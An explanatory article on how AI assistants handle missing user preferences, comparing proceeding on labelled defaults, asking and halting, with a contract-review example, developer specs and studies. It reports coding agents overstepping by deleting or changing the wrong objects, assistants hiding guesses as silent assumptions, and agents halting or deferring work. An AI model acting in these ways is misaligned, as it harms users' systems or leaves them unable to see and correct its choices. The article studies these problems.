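# Proceed on default assumptions, ask, or halt: what an AI assistant should do when its principal's preferences are missing

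## When an assistant does not know what its user wants

AI assistants that run on large language models work from written instructions, which almost never specify every preference that matters to the task. A user may ask for a summary without saying how long it should be, or a company may have an assistant check contracts without telling it which terms the company accepts. The assistant can proceed on a default assumption and mark the result as provisional, ask for the missing preference, or halt, which means withholding the work, or one consequential part of it, until somebody supplies the preference. Researchers study this choice under several names, including clarification, abstention and underspecification.

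In a hypothetical case, a laboratory equipment maker installs an assistant for routine legal work. On the first morning, an employee in purchasing uploads a confidentiality agreement from a prospective supplier and asks the assistant to mark up any terms the company should not accept. The agreement would bind the company to secrecy for five years, make it liable without limit for any leak, and send disputes to the courts of the supplier's home country. Nobody at the company has written down whether it accepts such terms. Some firms routinely sign them and others never would, and the assistant cannot tell from legal knowledge alone which kind of firm this is.

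If the assistant proceeds, it marks up the whole agreement. It changes the secrecy period from five years to three and adds a cap on liability. A note at the top explains that the company has recorded no position on how long secrecy should last, that the review assumes three years is the longest the company will accept, and that the employee should correct this if it is wrong. A second note covers the cap. Notes like these are labels, and the marked-up agreement is provisional output.

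The assistant could ask the employee, before finishing, for the longest period of secrecy the company accepts. The employee may know, or may have to ask the finance director.

If the assistant halts, the employee gets no mark-up. The assistant explains that it has no company positions to judge the agreement against and lists the decisions it needs. A contract-review skill from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a rule of this kind. Halting usually involves asking as well, but if no answer arrives, an assistant that has halted continues to withhold the work, while one that has only asked might eventually proceed on a default.

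A fourth response, the silent assumption, can occur without anyone designing it. The assistant acts on its default assumption without saying so: it changes five years to three and returns the mark-up with no note. The change looks like all the others, some of which correct plain drafting errors, so the employee cannot tell that it rests on a guess about company policy. The supplier may well learn of the guess before anybody with authority at the company does.

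Plans from coding assistants can have the same problem. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, the software developer Leth (2026) complains that considered choices and arbitrary ones "arrive in the same tone of voice". One such plan stored a user's list of categories in an app's settings, the obvious place for it. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. Settings did not sync between devices, so the list had to move into the app's main data model, which added several other tasks. The original plan had not marked the storage location as a default.

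Asking, labelling and halting are justified only when they are better than a silent assumption. A question interrupts somebody, a label takes up a reader's attention and a halt delays the work, while a silent assumption has no immediate drawback. Silent assumptions are also often right, and no assistant can avoid them altogether. Reviewing the agreement involves dozens of unstated choices, such as whether to comment in the margin or in the text and how blunt to be, and a mark-up that listed them all would make the five-year term easy to miss. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how often an unmarked guess would be wrong and how much damage it would do before somebody caught it.

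Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found similar responses in deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. They removed or blurred details in complete research questions and sorted three agents' responses into Ask, Assume (state an assumption and go on) and Unaware (answer as though nothing were missing). Unaware was the most common response for every agent, which fits the finding of Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, that models often commit to one reading instead of asking. Unaware is not quite the same as the silent assumption, because an assistant can also notice a gap and fill it without saying so, but the two look identical to the person who reads the result.

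In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed a missing preference. They suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious. If so, the stated assumptions cluster on the harder questions, and the comparison is weak evidence that stating an assumption does any harm. Stating an assumption is useful because a reader can then correct the guess, but the experiment had no such reader, and the statement alone does not change the quality of the guess.

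### Preferences, facts and permissions

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions and wishes the assistant acts on. The term comes from the law of agency. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, applies it to Anthropic itself, to operators (businesses and individuals that build on the model) and to users (whoever is talking to it). In the contract case, the equipment firm is the operator and the purchasing employee is the user. The supplier is not a principal, although the assistant should still deal honestly with it. The distinction between the firm and the employee matters because the employee who can answer a question about secrecy periods may not be entitled to decide it.

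A preference is missing when a principal would want something decided a certain way but has not told the assistant. Anthropic describes a similar idea, background desiderata, which are implicit standards a response should meet even though nobody has stated them. Its example is a user who probably does not want the assistant to switch to another programming language halfway through a job. The assistant can infer this from the existing code, so not every missing preference requires a question. Anthropic adds that users might not mention such standards even if asked to spell out their goals, so an assistant that relies on open questions may miss them.

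Whether such a gap makes a request underspecified depends on what other information the assistant has. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording, together with the available context, does not uniquely determine the sequence of actions the user intended. The paper distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of language. A request with one clear meaning can still be underspecified, and more context can resolve that without any change in wording. For example, the employee's request would become well specified if the equipment firm recorded that it accepts three years, a capped liability and only its own courts.

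A request is underspecified when, with all available context, it still fits several materially different results. The differences must be material because almost no request can "uniquely determine" its result; even two competent reviews of the same agreement will differ in punctuation. An example from She and colleagues easily meets this definition. A user tells an agent to "handle" some requests, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. It could as well have rejected them or simply reported them, and nothing in the context favoured paying.

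Other gaps look like missing preferences but need different remedies. For example, the assistant may not know whether the company already has a confidentiality agreement with this supplier. That is a missing fact, probably recorded in a contracts folder, so asking the employee would be unnecessary and assuming an answer would be careless. Wen and colleagues argue that research agents should learn to distinguish uncertainty that further searching can resolve from information that only the user has. The distinction is not always clear, because facts can be evidence of a preference. Forty signed agreements, all with terms of three years or less, are decent evidence that the company prefers short terms, though they may simply reflect what suppliers happened to offer.

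A missing permission is different again. The assistant may know exactly what the company wants the agreement to look like and still have no authority to send the mark-up to the supplier, let alone to sign. Better guessing does not help, because someone with the authority has to grant permission. Conflicting instructions are a separate problem from missing ones. If the firm's written policy allows three years at most but the employee says to accept the supplier's terms as they stand, the assistant needs to know which instruction prevails.

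In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) make similar distinctions for agents that act through software tools. In a specification gap, the agent lacks an input that the tool requires; in a verification gap, it cannot confirm the state of the world; and in an authority gap, nobody has approved a binding or high-impact step. In one of their examples, a manager tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". They treat this as a specification gap because the payroll tool needs an employee identifier, an amount and a reason. The missing information can also be sorted into the categories above. Which Sarah the manager means is perhaps a question of fact, if only one Sarah reports to this manager. The size of the bonus is a matter of preference, and whether this manager may award bonuses is a question of permission.

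This definition is practical because ordinary software can check for an empty field without relying on the model's judgement. But it would miss the contract case. A tool that saves a marked-up document requires a document and some edits, and the assistant can supply both without knowing the company's position on secrecy. Missing preferences of this sort often leave no field empty, which is a large part of why assistants so easily make silent assumptions.

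*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks on which agents should sometimes hold back, likewise lists a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints and high stakes as separate reasons not to act. Stakes deserve their own entry because they change how much any gap in the assistant's knowledge matters, without being such a gap themselves.

### Details of one task and standing preferences

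Some missing preferences concern a single job. Knowing whether the equipment firm wants this supplier enough to accept unusual terms helps in this negotiation but will be of little use next month. Others are standing preferences, such as the longest confidentiality period the firm will normally accept, which comes up with every agreement.

A question about a recurring preference can be useful across many tasks, while a question about a one-off detail has to be worth asking for a single task. If the firm signs a hundred of these agreements a year, one recorded answer about the secrecy period serves them all, whereas a wrong silent assumption can be repeated in every one. But an assistant that records answers can mistake a one-off decision for a rule. If an employee accepts five years because this supplier is the only source of a component, an assistant that records the answer as company policy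 will wrongly make that concession the default for later agreements.

Request logs that Wen and colleagues collected before their experiment give some evidence of what people leave out. They compared the first and final versions of 203 questions that researchers had put to a research agent and then reworded. The final version added something new in 176 of them. Of these, 45% had originally lacked a limit of scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% what the study calls a preference, which means criteria, comparisons or a format for the answer. Some questions lacked more than one. Scope limits are mostly details of a single task, but they are also missing preferences in the wider sense, because an assistant can't find out by searching which decade a user cares about. Formats and criteria seem more likely to recur across tasks.

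Deliberately removing the narrower "preferences" generally lowered the answers' scores less than removing other kinds of information, and often not by a statistically significant amount. This does not establish that such preferences are safe to guess. The logs came from three junior researchers over two weeks and included only questions that someone had reworded. The experiment also had far fewer test questions with a preference to remove than with a scope limit (27 against 274 in the largest of the three question sets), so a real effect would have been harder to detect. Guessing wrong about a contract's liability clause can also do considerably more harm than guessing wrong about a research report's format.

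### Combining the responses

An assistant can combine different responses within one task. It can mark up the entire agreement using labelled defaults, then put the question about secrecy next to the clause it affects. This gives the employee a draft to react to, and most of the review is usable whatever the answer. The assistant can also ask the question immediately and continue with the clauses that do not depend on the reply.

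Another combination is to do everything except one consequential step. For an authority gap, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the agent prepare everything, state exactly what it is about to do and what that will change, and wait for explicit approval. In the contract case, the assistant would prepare the mark-up and the covering email but not send the email. This also works for a missing preference, because the user can correct a wrong default in the draft before it becomes an offer to the supplier.

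The timing of the pause then matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues describe a travel agent whose user wants to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and only then reported the problem, leaving the user with neither booking. Under the paper's scoring, an agent does not count as having held back if it carries out the critical action while voicing doubts, or if it stops partway through without saying so. Both rules also apply to an assistant that does not know what its user wants. A label attached to an irreversible step comes too late to help, and if the assistant halts without telling the user, it appears to have crashed.

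### Why longer tasks raise the stakes

A wrong default in a five-minute review wastes about five minutes. But assistants increasingly carry out long, multistep tasks with greater autonomy, as Anthropic writes of its Claude models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that when an agent makes an unverified assumption at step two, later steps build on it until the agent is working from a pile of inferences that nobody has checked. The user may discover the problem only after reading a long finished product, and must then work out which early choice caused it and pay for another run.

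Asking also causes longer delays when nobody is there to answer. Anthropic notes that operators often do not watch a conversation in real time and that some run automated pipelines with no human user. Suppose the equipment firm asks its new assistant one evening to sort 300 old supplier agreements into those it can accept and those it should renegotiate. If the assistant silently assumes what secrecy period the firm accepts, it could missort a large share of them by morning. If it stops to ask at seven, after everybody has gone home, it could sit idle for fourteen hours. But it could read all 300 and record the length of each secrecy period without knowing what the firm accepts, and leave only the sorting until somebody answers.

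## What developers prescribe and what models do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how they want their models to behave, and the two give broadly similar advice on requests that leave something out. The model should make a sensible attempt, ask when the ambiguity matters, and take more care when a mistake would be hard to undo. In experiments, models usually make the attempt but seldom ask, and they are only slightly more cautious when they could cause serious damage.

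### OpenAI's Model Spec

When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if possible, state its assumptions, and ask for clarification when warranted. A robust answer is presumably one that works for several readings of the request.

The same text discourages trivial questions. The model should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". In the contract case, the model could use that assumption to decide how politely to word a margin comment, but not how long a confidentiality period the company accepts, because reasonable companies disagree about that.

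The rules are stricter for agents, which may spend money or delete files. OpenAI accepts that agents must fill in missing details, because confirming every step would be impractical. But the agent and the user should first share an understanding of what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The agent has to stay within this scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Each scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope.

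In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London, using a saved travel account for everything. The model replies with a list of what it intends to book. It says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights and proposes a budget of $4,000, although the user mentioned neither. Then it asks whether to go ahead. The user can confirm both defaults with a single "yes" or correct either one before the model spends anything.

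OpenAI also warns that a scope can be too narrow. If an agent keeps asking users to confirm trivial actions, they may get into the habit of approving everything. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. That fits OpenAI's worry, but it may simply mean that most prompts concerned harmless actions.

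Under the rules on side effects, the model should prefer steps that it can easily reverse. For example, if a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the model should offer to archive them instead, and it should show the user a list of newsletters to review before unsubscribing from any. If the model still does not know how the user would trade off cost, speed and quality, it should make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoid significant risks that nobody has approved.

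OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and reorganised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The guidance on unclear requests seems to have changed little in substance. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. According to Mowshowitz, the model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous question if possible, seek clarification as needed, or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection.

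In 2025, controlling side effects was a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override. It is now a user-level rule, which either can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he passes on an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The 2025 text did let users decide which side effects were acceptable. Without an explicit instruction, the model should still be careful, and users will often say nothing about side effects.

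The revision also adds a subsection called "consider context carefully". It explains how the model should use past conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should not overgeneralise from such evidence or let it override the details of a request. Mowshowitz reports that the model should work the information in silently or naturally when possible.

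Memory can spare the user many questions, but a preference inferred from a conversation months earlier is still a guess. If the model applies it without saying so, the user may not notice there is anything to correct. The new text limits such inferences by stating that the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

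Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, avoid making too many assumptions about what they "really" want, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The constitution treats a lack of operator instructions mainly as a clue about the audience. If there is no operator prompt, Claude is probably talking to a developer through Anthropic's programming interface, and should act as a good general collaborator for that kind of person. If there is a prompt but it does not cover the situation, Claude should lean towards being helpful within the spirit of the prompt. This second case applies to the equipment maker's assistant. The company set it up for routine legal work, so it should clearly help with the confidentiality agreement,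 but the spirit of the prompt does not indicate how many years to put in it.

The constitution says that waiting for a person can add a lot of time to a long autonomous task. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask somebody, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep doing useful work in the meantime. Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then.

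Anthropic also publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions, that it gives Claude in its own apps. In the November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told the model to do its best with an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. Anthropic revises these prompts when it releases new models, so the current instructions may differ. The prompts do not apply to products that other businesses build directly on the model, so the same Claude model might attempt an ambiguous request in Anthropic's app but ask for clarification in another company's product.

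The two companies differ more in method than in their advice. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as consisting of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as emphasising character, and he thinks the October revision may have widened the contrast. OpenAI's 2025 text suggests recording an agent's scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, cut-off time and maximum cost. Ordinary software could enforce those limits, whereas Anthropic depends more on Claude to judge when a pause is worthwhile. But a written scope only resolves the uncertainties that somebody anticipated. The contract assistant could have a clear rule against emailing suppliers and still not know what secrecy period the company accepts.

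Neither document sets a threshold for how uncertain the model must be, or how bad a mistake would have to be, before it should ask. Both also describe intended behavior. OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the document. Outside researchers have looked more directly at what models do when a request is incomplete.

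### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model might fail to ask because it does not detect that anything is missing, or it might detect the gap and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They took 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators have marked questions with more than one plausible answer. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

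They gave the questions to ten models in two ways. In one, the model judged whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it replied to the question, and a second model recorded whether the reply contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. Most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions, often 60–80%, but they almost never asked for clarification when replying. The Claude models asked most often, but never for more than about 5% of ambiguous questions.

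Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but do not show it, and they suspect the cause is training that rewards answers over questions. The evidence for recognition is weaker than the 60–80% figure suggests, because most of the models also tended to call clear questions ambiguous and were noticeably worse at recognising those. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones without being able to distinguish them from clear ones.

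The experiment also made asking unlikely, since the instruction in the second condition was to answer the question directly. The scoring had no separate category for answers that state an assumption or cover several readings. A reply that named the actress in each version of *Annie* would be excellent, and the kind of robust answer OpenAI recommends, but it would count as an ordinary answer. So the study is good evidence that these models rarely asked, but not that they always made silent assumptions.

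Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, with average accuracy on ambiguous questions rising from 46% to 55%. But the models then asked for clarification even less often, and did not get better at recognising ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. In the contract case, a folder of old agreements would help the assistant write a convincing mark-up, but might similarly make it less likely to notice that nobody has decided on a secrecy period.

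All ten models are now old. The newest OpenAI model was GPT-4.1, and the Claude models were from the 3.5 generation. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* describes a related weakness in a task where models can request hidden values one at a time. The models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they tended to underestimate how much was missing, and their estimates got worse as the researchers hid more. A model with this weakness might ask one sensible question and then proceed as if nothing else were missing.

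### Coding agents that act on a guess

Ji and colleagues studied agents whose wrong guesses would delete or change something, rather than produce a wrong answer as in the question-answering study. Their tasks come from software operations, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert.

They wrote 69 tasks and put each into 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they expressed the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether the action would affect a contained area or a shared, live system. For example, an instruction might name an exact branch or refer to "the old one" when several branches fit. Each task's environment and correct action stayed the same across all its wordings. After each run, a program checked what had changed and recorded an overstep if the agent had touched the wrong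 object or done more than the task required.

The researchers tested three models in up to two harnesses each. A harness is the software that runs a model's commands and returns the results. OpenCode works with models from different companies, while Claude Code is Anthropic's harness and Codex is OpenAI's. The table gives percentages of all runs. "Deferred" means the agent stopped with an analysis, a plan or a dry run, without asking a clear question.

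| Harness and model | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Asked | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 25.7 | 2.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 0.2 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

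The remaining runs appear to have ended without an informative message. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked, so it completed the most tasks correctly but also overstepped the most.

Depending on the configuration, agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The table shows that they overstepped in 27–46% of all runs, although the paper's abstract gives the higher range for all runs. Not every overstep resulted from a vague instruction. Even when the prompt named the exact target, only 68% of actions were fully correct, compared with 9% for the vaguest targets. Vague wording about the intended action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 51% to 29%.

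The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when the effects would stay contained (65.5%). This falls well short of the special caution that OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for. Since only the wording of the prompt changed, the agents may have responded less to the stakes than they would on a live system. They also ran with all confirmation steps switched off, and two of the three models are small, so the rates don't predict how often accidents would happen at a company that uses stronger models and reviews their actions.

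Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but they did not consistently ask more as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives the agent an easy question to ask. If three branches fit the description, for example, the agent can ask which one the user means. A vague purpose gives it nothing so concrete to ask about, and it may not ask about a dangerous action at all if every detail seems clear.

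### Why the harness changes how often a model asks

Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from whether the harness has a tool for asking the user. An agent repeatedly chooses its next action from the tools it has, so a tool for asking makes a question as easy to choose as a command. Without one, the model can ask only by stopping and writing a question as its final message, an option that isn't in its list of tools. In OpenCode, it more often stopped with a dry run instead.

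This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The harnesses may also differ in their standing instructions and in how they present a task, and OpenAI could have trained the model to work with its own harness. Adding only the tool to OpenCode would show how much the tool matters.

The choice of model made a larger difference. In OpenCode, the share of runs in which the model asked a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 38.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked only slightly more often in Claude Code.

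Asking more questions did not reduce mistakes, either. When Codex-5.1-mini moved from OpenCode to its own harness, it asked in an extra 21% of runs but overstepped just as often. The share of correct actions fell by almost 10 percentage points, and deferrals and refusals also fell. Many of the additional questions seem to have come in cases where the model would otherwise have acted correctly or stopped. Ji and colleagues recommend choosing a harness with a tool for asking. Such a tool may well turn some useless dry runs into useful questions, but their figures give no evidence that it prevents wrong actions.

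### Deep research agents

The most detailed evidence about stated assumptions comes from Wen and colleagues, whose study of deep research agents sorted responses into Ask, Assume and Unaware. They took complete research questions from three existing benchmarks and had a language model write up to four incomplete versions of each. One version omitted the limits on scope. Another replaced technical terms with generic words, so that the name of a species became "a fungus". A third omitted the user's preferences about the answer, and the last combined all the changes that applied.

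Two of the researchers checked the results and corrected some of them. To see whether the rewritten questions resembled real ones, they applied the method to questions from their request logs and asked another model to pick out the artificial version from a pair. The model was right 58% and 54% of the time in two rounds, not much better than chance.

Three agents then answered both the complete and the incomplete questions: DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two fairly small models trained for this work, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. A judge model scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. The scores on incomplete questions therefore measure how well an agent guessed what the complete question asked for.

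Removing details from a question often lowered scores substantially. On the ResearchQA benchmark, DR Tulu's average score was 0.79 for complete questions, 0.62 for questions without scope limits, 0.57 for questions with vague terms, and 0.29 for questions with all these details removed. There was no significant change in how often a cited source supported its claim. A user could therefore check the references and find nothing unusual, even if the report answers a different question from the one they had in mind.

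The agents seldom asked what the user meant. When everything was missing, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked in at most 2% of cases on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4 asked in 13–18%. This may be partly because asking was not much use. The version of DR Tulu that supplied the request logs cannot hold a multi-turn conversation, so a user who wants to clarify something has to submit a new question.

With blurred terms, GPT-5.4 asked in 9.5% of cases on two of the three benchmarks and never on the third. With missing scope, it asked in at most 1.7% of cases. A question about "a fungus" is visibly incomplete, while a question about a drug for bleeding seems complete even if the user only cares about bleeding after a tonsillectomy. This fits the finding that coding agents mostly ask about unclear targets. Su and Cardie likewise found that models mentioned scope much less than people did when explaining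 why a question was ambiguous. If agents mainly detect gaps that are visible in the wording, they will often miss preferences like the company's position on secrecy, because the request to mark up the agreement seems complete without it.

### Do stated assumptions lower quality?

The larger quality losses in answers with stated assumptions are not a good reason for designers to avoid labeling assumptions, because the agents themselves determined which answers stated one.

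If agents mainly notice serious gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest, that alone could make answers with stated assumptions look much worse than the rest. Suppose an agent answers 100 incomplete questions. In 80 of them the gap is mild and lowers the answer's quality by 5 points, and in the other 20 it is severe and lowers it by 40, whether or not the agent mentions the gap. If the agent notices 2 of the mild gaps and 15 of the severe ones, and states an assumption each time, those 17 answers lose an average of 36 points and the other 83 lose an average of 7, even though stating the assumptions had no effect.

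The comparison also pooled all the agents and benchmarks, though assumptions appeared much more often in some than in others. With everything removed, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of its answers on one benchmark and in about 13% on the other two. The two groups of answers therefore differed in their mix of questions and agents, and possibly in their gaps.

In the fungus example, the original question was how temperature affects the nets that one species uses to trap its prey. When the name of the species was left out, DR Tulu wrote that it would interpret "trapping nets" in two ways, and covered both fungi that trap worms and structures in the fruiting bodies of other fungi. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Deleting the statement about its interpretation would hardly have raised the score, because the agent would still have lacked the name.

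But noticing the gap might have hurt the answer in another way. The agent split its answer between two readings, and a lucky guess at one would probably have scored better. If agents that notice a gap tend to hedge like this, their answers could be worse by this measure, though because of the hedging and not the label. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning an agent to state its assumption or leave it unstated, while keeping its interpretation the same.

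When only the user's preferences were missing, DR Tulu's average on ResearchQA fell no lower than 0.69, and on another benchmark it rose from 0.48 to 0.50. Wen and colleagues therefore advise users to focus on stating the scope and using precise terms.

That is sensible advice for research questions, but the scores may understate what users lose when an agent has to guess their preferences. A judge that mainly checks whether a report covers the right content will deduct little for a long essay, even if the user wanted a one-page table to take into a meeting.

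## Working out whether to proceed, ask or stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to ask when a mistake would matter, but neither quantifies how much it must matter. A designer can do this by comparing the expected losses from proceeding, asking and stopping. For each response, the designer lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the loss from each by its probability, and adds up the results. The response with the lowest total leads to the smallest average loss over many similar cases.

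### Thresholds for acting and asking

This approach is older than language models. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened an email, LookOut used the wording to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in its best guess.

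Horvitz assigns each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and the expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. The two are equal at a threshold probability, p*. Rearranging the equations gives

p* = L / (L + B)

where L is how much worse an unwanted action is than leaving the user alone, and B is how much better a wanted action is than leaving the user to do the work. If L and B are equal, the assistant should act when p is above one half. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, it should act only above 90%.

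Asking is usually worse than doing what the user wants but better than doing something the user does not want. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0.2 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants the action and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the assistant should do nothing when p is below one third, ask when it is between one third and three quarters, and act when it is higher. If asking were worth only 0.6, it would not be the best choice at any value of p.

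The thresholds depend on context. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar window is then more annoying. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the assistant fails to help. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly, and Horvitz notes that this amounts to assuming certain utilities without stating them.

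For LookOut, doing nothing was often a good choice, because the user could still open the calendar by hand. The purchasing employee, however, has asked the contract assistant for a mark-up, so its help is wanted and only the terms are uncertain. Doing nothing would leave the employee without the work. LookOut also had a useful intermediate option. When it could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing.

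### The value of a question

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve what the assistant does next by more than the question costs. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for language-model agents as

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

Here V is the expected utility of the best available action, given what the agent believes at the time. To value a question, the agent calculates V for each possible answer, averages the results weighted by each answer's probability, and subtracts the value of acting immediately. It then subtracts the utility lost by asking. The agent asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts if none is positive.

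Asking has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is. Suppose a supplier proposes two years of secrecy, and the assistant does not know whether the company's limit is three years or five. It would accept the clause in either case, so a question about the limit would be over-asking.

The main advantage of using the value of information instead of a confidence threshold is that it accounts for the stakes. Under a threshold, an agent asks whenever it is less than, say, 90% sure. Dong and colleagues tested the difference in two versions of twenty questions, one in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and one in which a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. An agent with a single threshold treats the two versions alike, but the value of information is higher for the diagnosis.

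In their method, a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, predicts how the user would answer a closed question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each hypothetical answer. With a small penalty per question, the method scored 14.14 in the mixed game, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across the game, flight-recommendation and shopping tasks, it matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

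Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune. But it still needs a utility for each outcome and a penalty for each question, which the researchers supplied. A company installing a contract assistant would have to estimate how bad an unwanted five-year term is, which may be harder than choosing a threshold.

Designers can use experiments to measure part of the value of asking. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, removes information from the instructions and measures how much an agent's performance drops, then how much it recovers when the agent can ask a simulated user.

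People seem to make roughly this calculation. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models the decision to ask using expected regret, which is how much someone stands to lose on average by acting now instead of with full information. In two experiments, one on replies to questions and one on practical actions, people tended to ask in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested did not show this pattern.

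### The cost of proceeding

For a default assumption, the expected cost of proceeding is

(1 − p)[q r + (1 − q) h] + t

where p is now the chance that the default is right, q is the chance that somebody notices an error in time to correct it, r is the cost of an error that somebody notices, h is the cost of one that nobody notices, and t is the time spent reading labels. A wrong default costs r with probability q and h otherwise, and t applies whether the default is right or wrong.

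In the contract case, suppose there is an 80% chance that the company's limit on secrecy is three years, as the assistant assumes. If the employee notices a wrong limit in the draft, correcting it takes 10 minutes. If nobody notices, the company later spends 30 minutes sorting out the clause with the supplier. The employee notices 30% of errors without a label and 70% with one, and reading the label takes a minute. Then

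silent assumption: 0.2 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30) = 4.8 minutes

labelled assumption: 0.2 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30) + 1 = 4.2 minutes

A question costs 5 minutes, including the interruption and the time to find the answer, so labelling is slightly better than either alternative. But if an unnoticed error costs 300 minutes, perhaps because the company signs the agreement and has to renegotiate it, asking is much the cheapest:

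| Response | Cost when h = 30 | Cost when h = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 4.8 | 42.6 |
| Labelled assumption | 4.2 | 20.4 |
| Question | 5 | 5 |

These figures are illustrative, and no study has measured them for contract review. In this example, the best response changes with h even though the assistant's confidence stays at 80%. With the other figures fixed, a silent assumption is best if h is below 22.5 minutes, a labelled one from there to about 43 minutes, and asking above that.

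Changing p instead gives thresholds like Horvitz's. When h is 30, the assistant should ask if p is below 75%, proceed but label its assumption if p is between 75% and 87.5%, and proceed silently above that. When h is 300, the two thresholds rise to about 96% and 99%.

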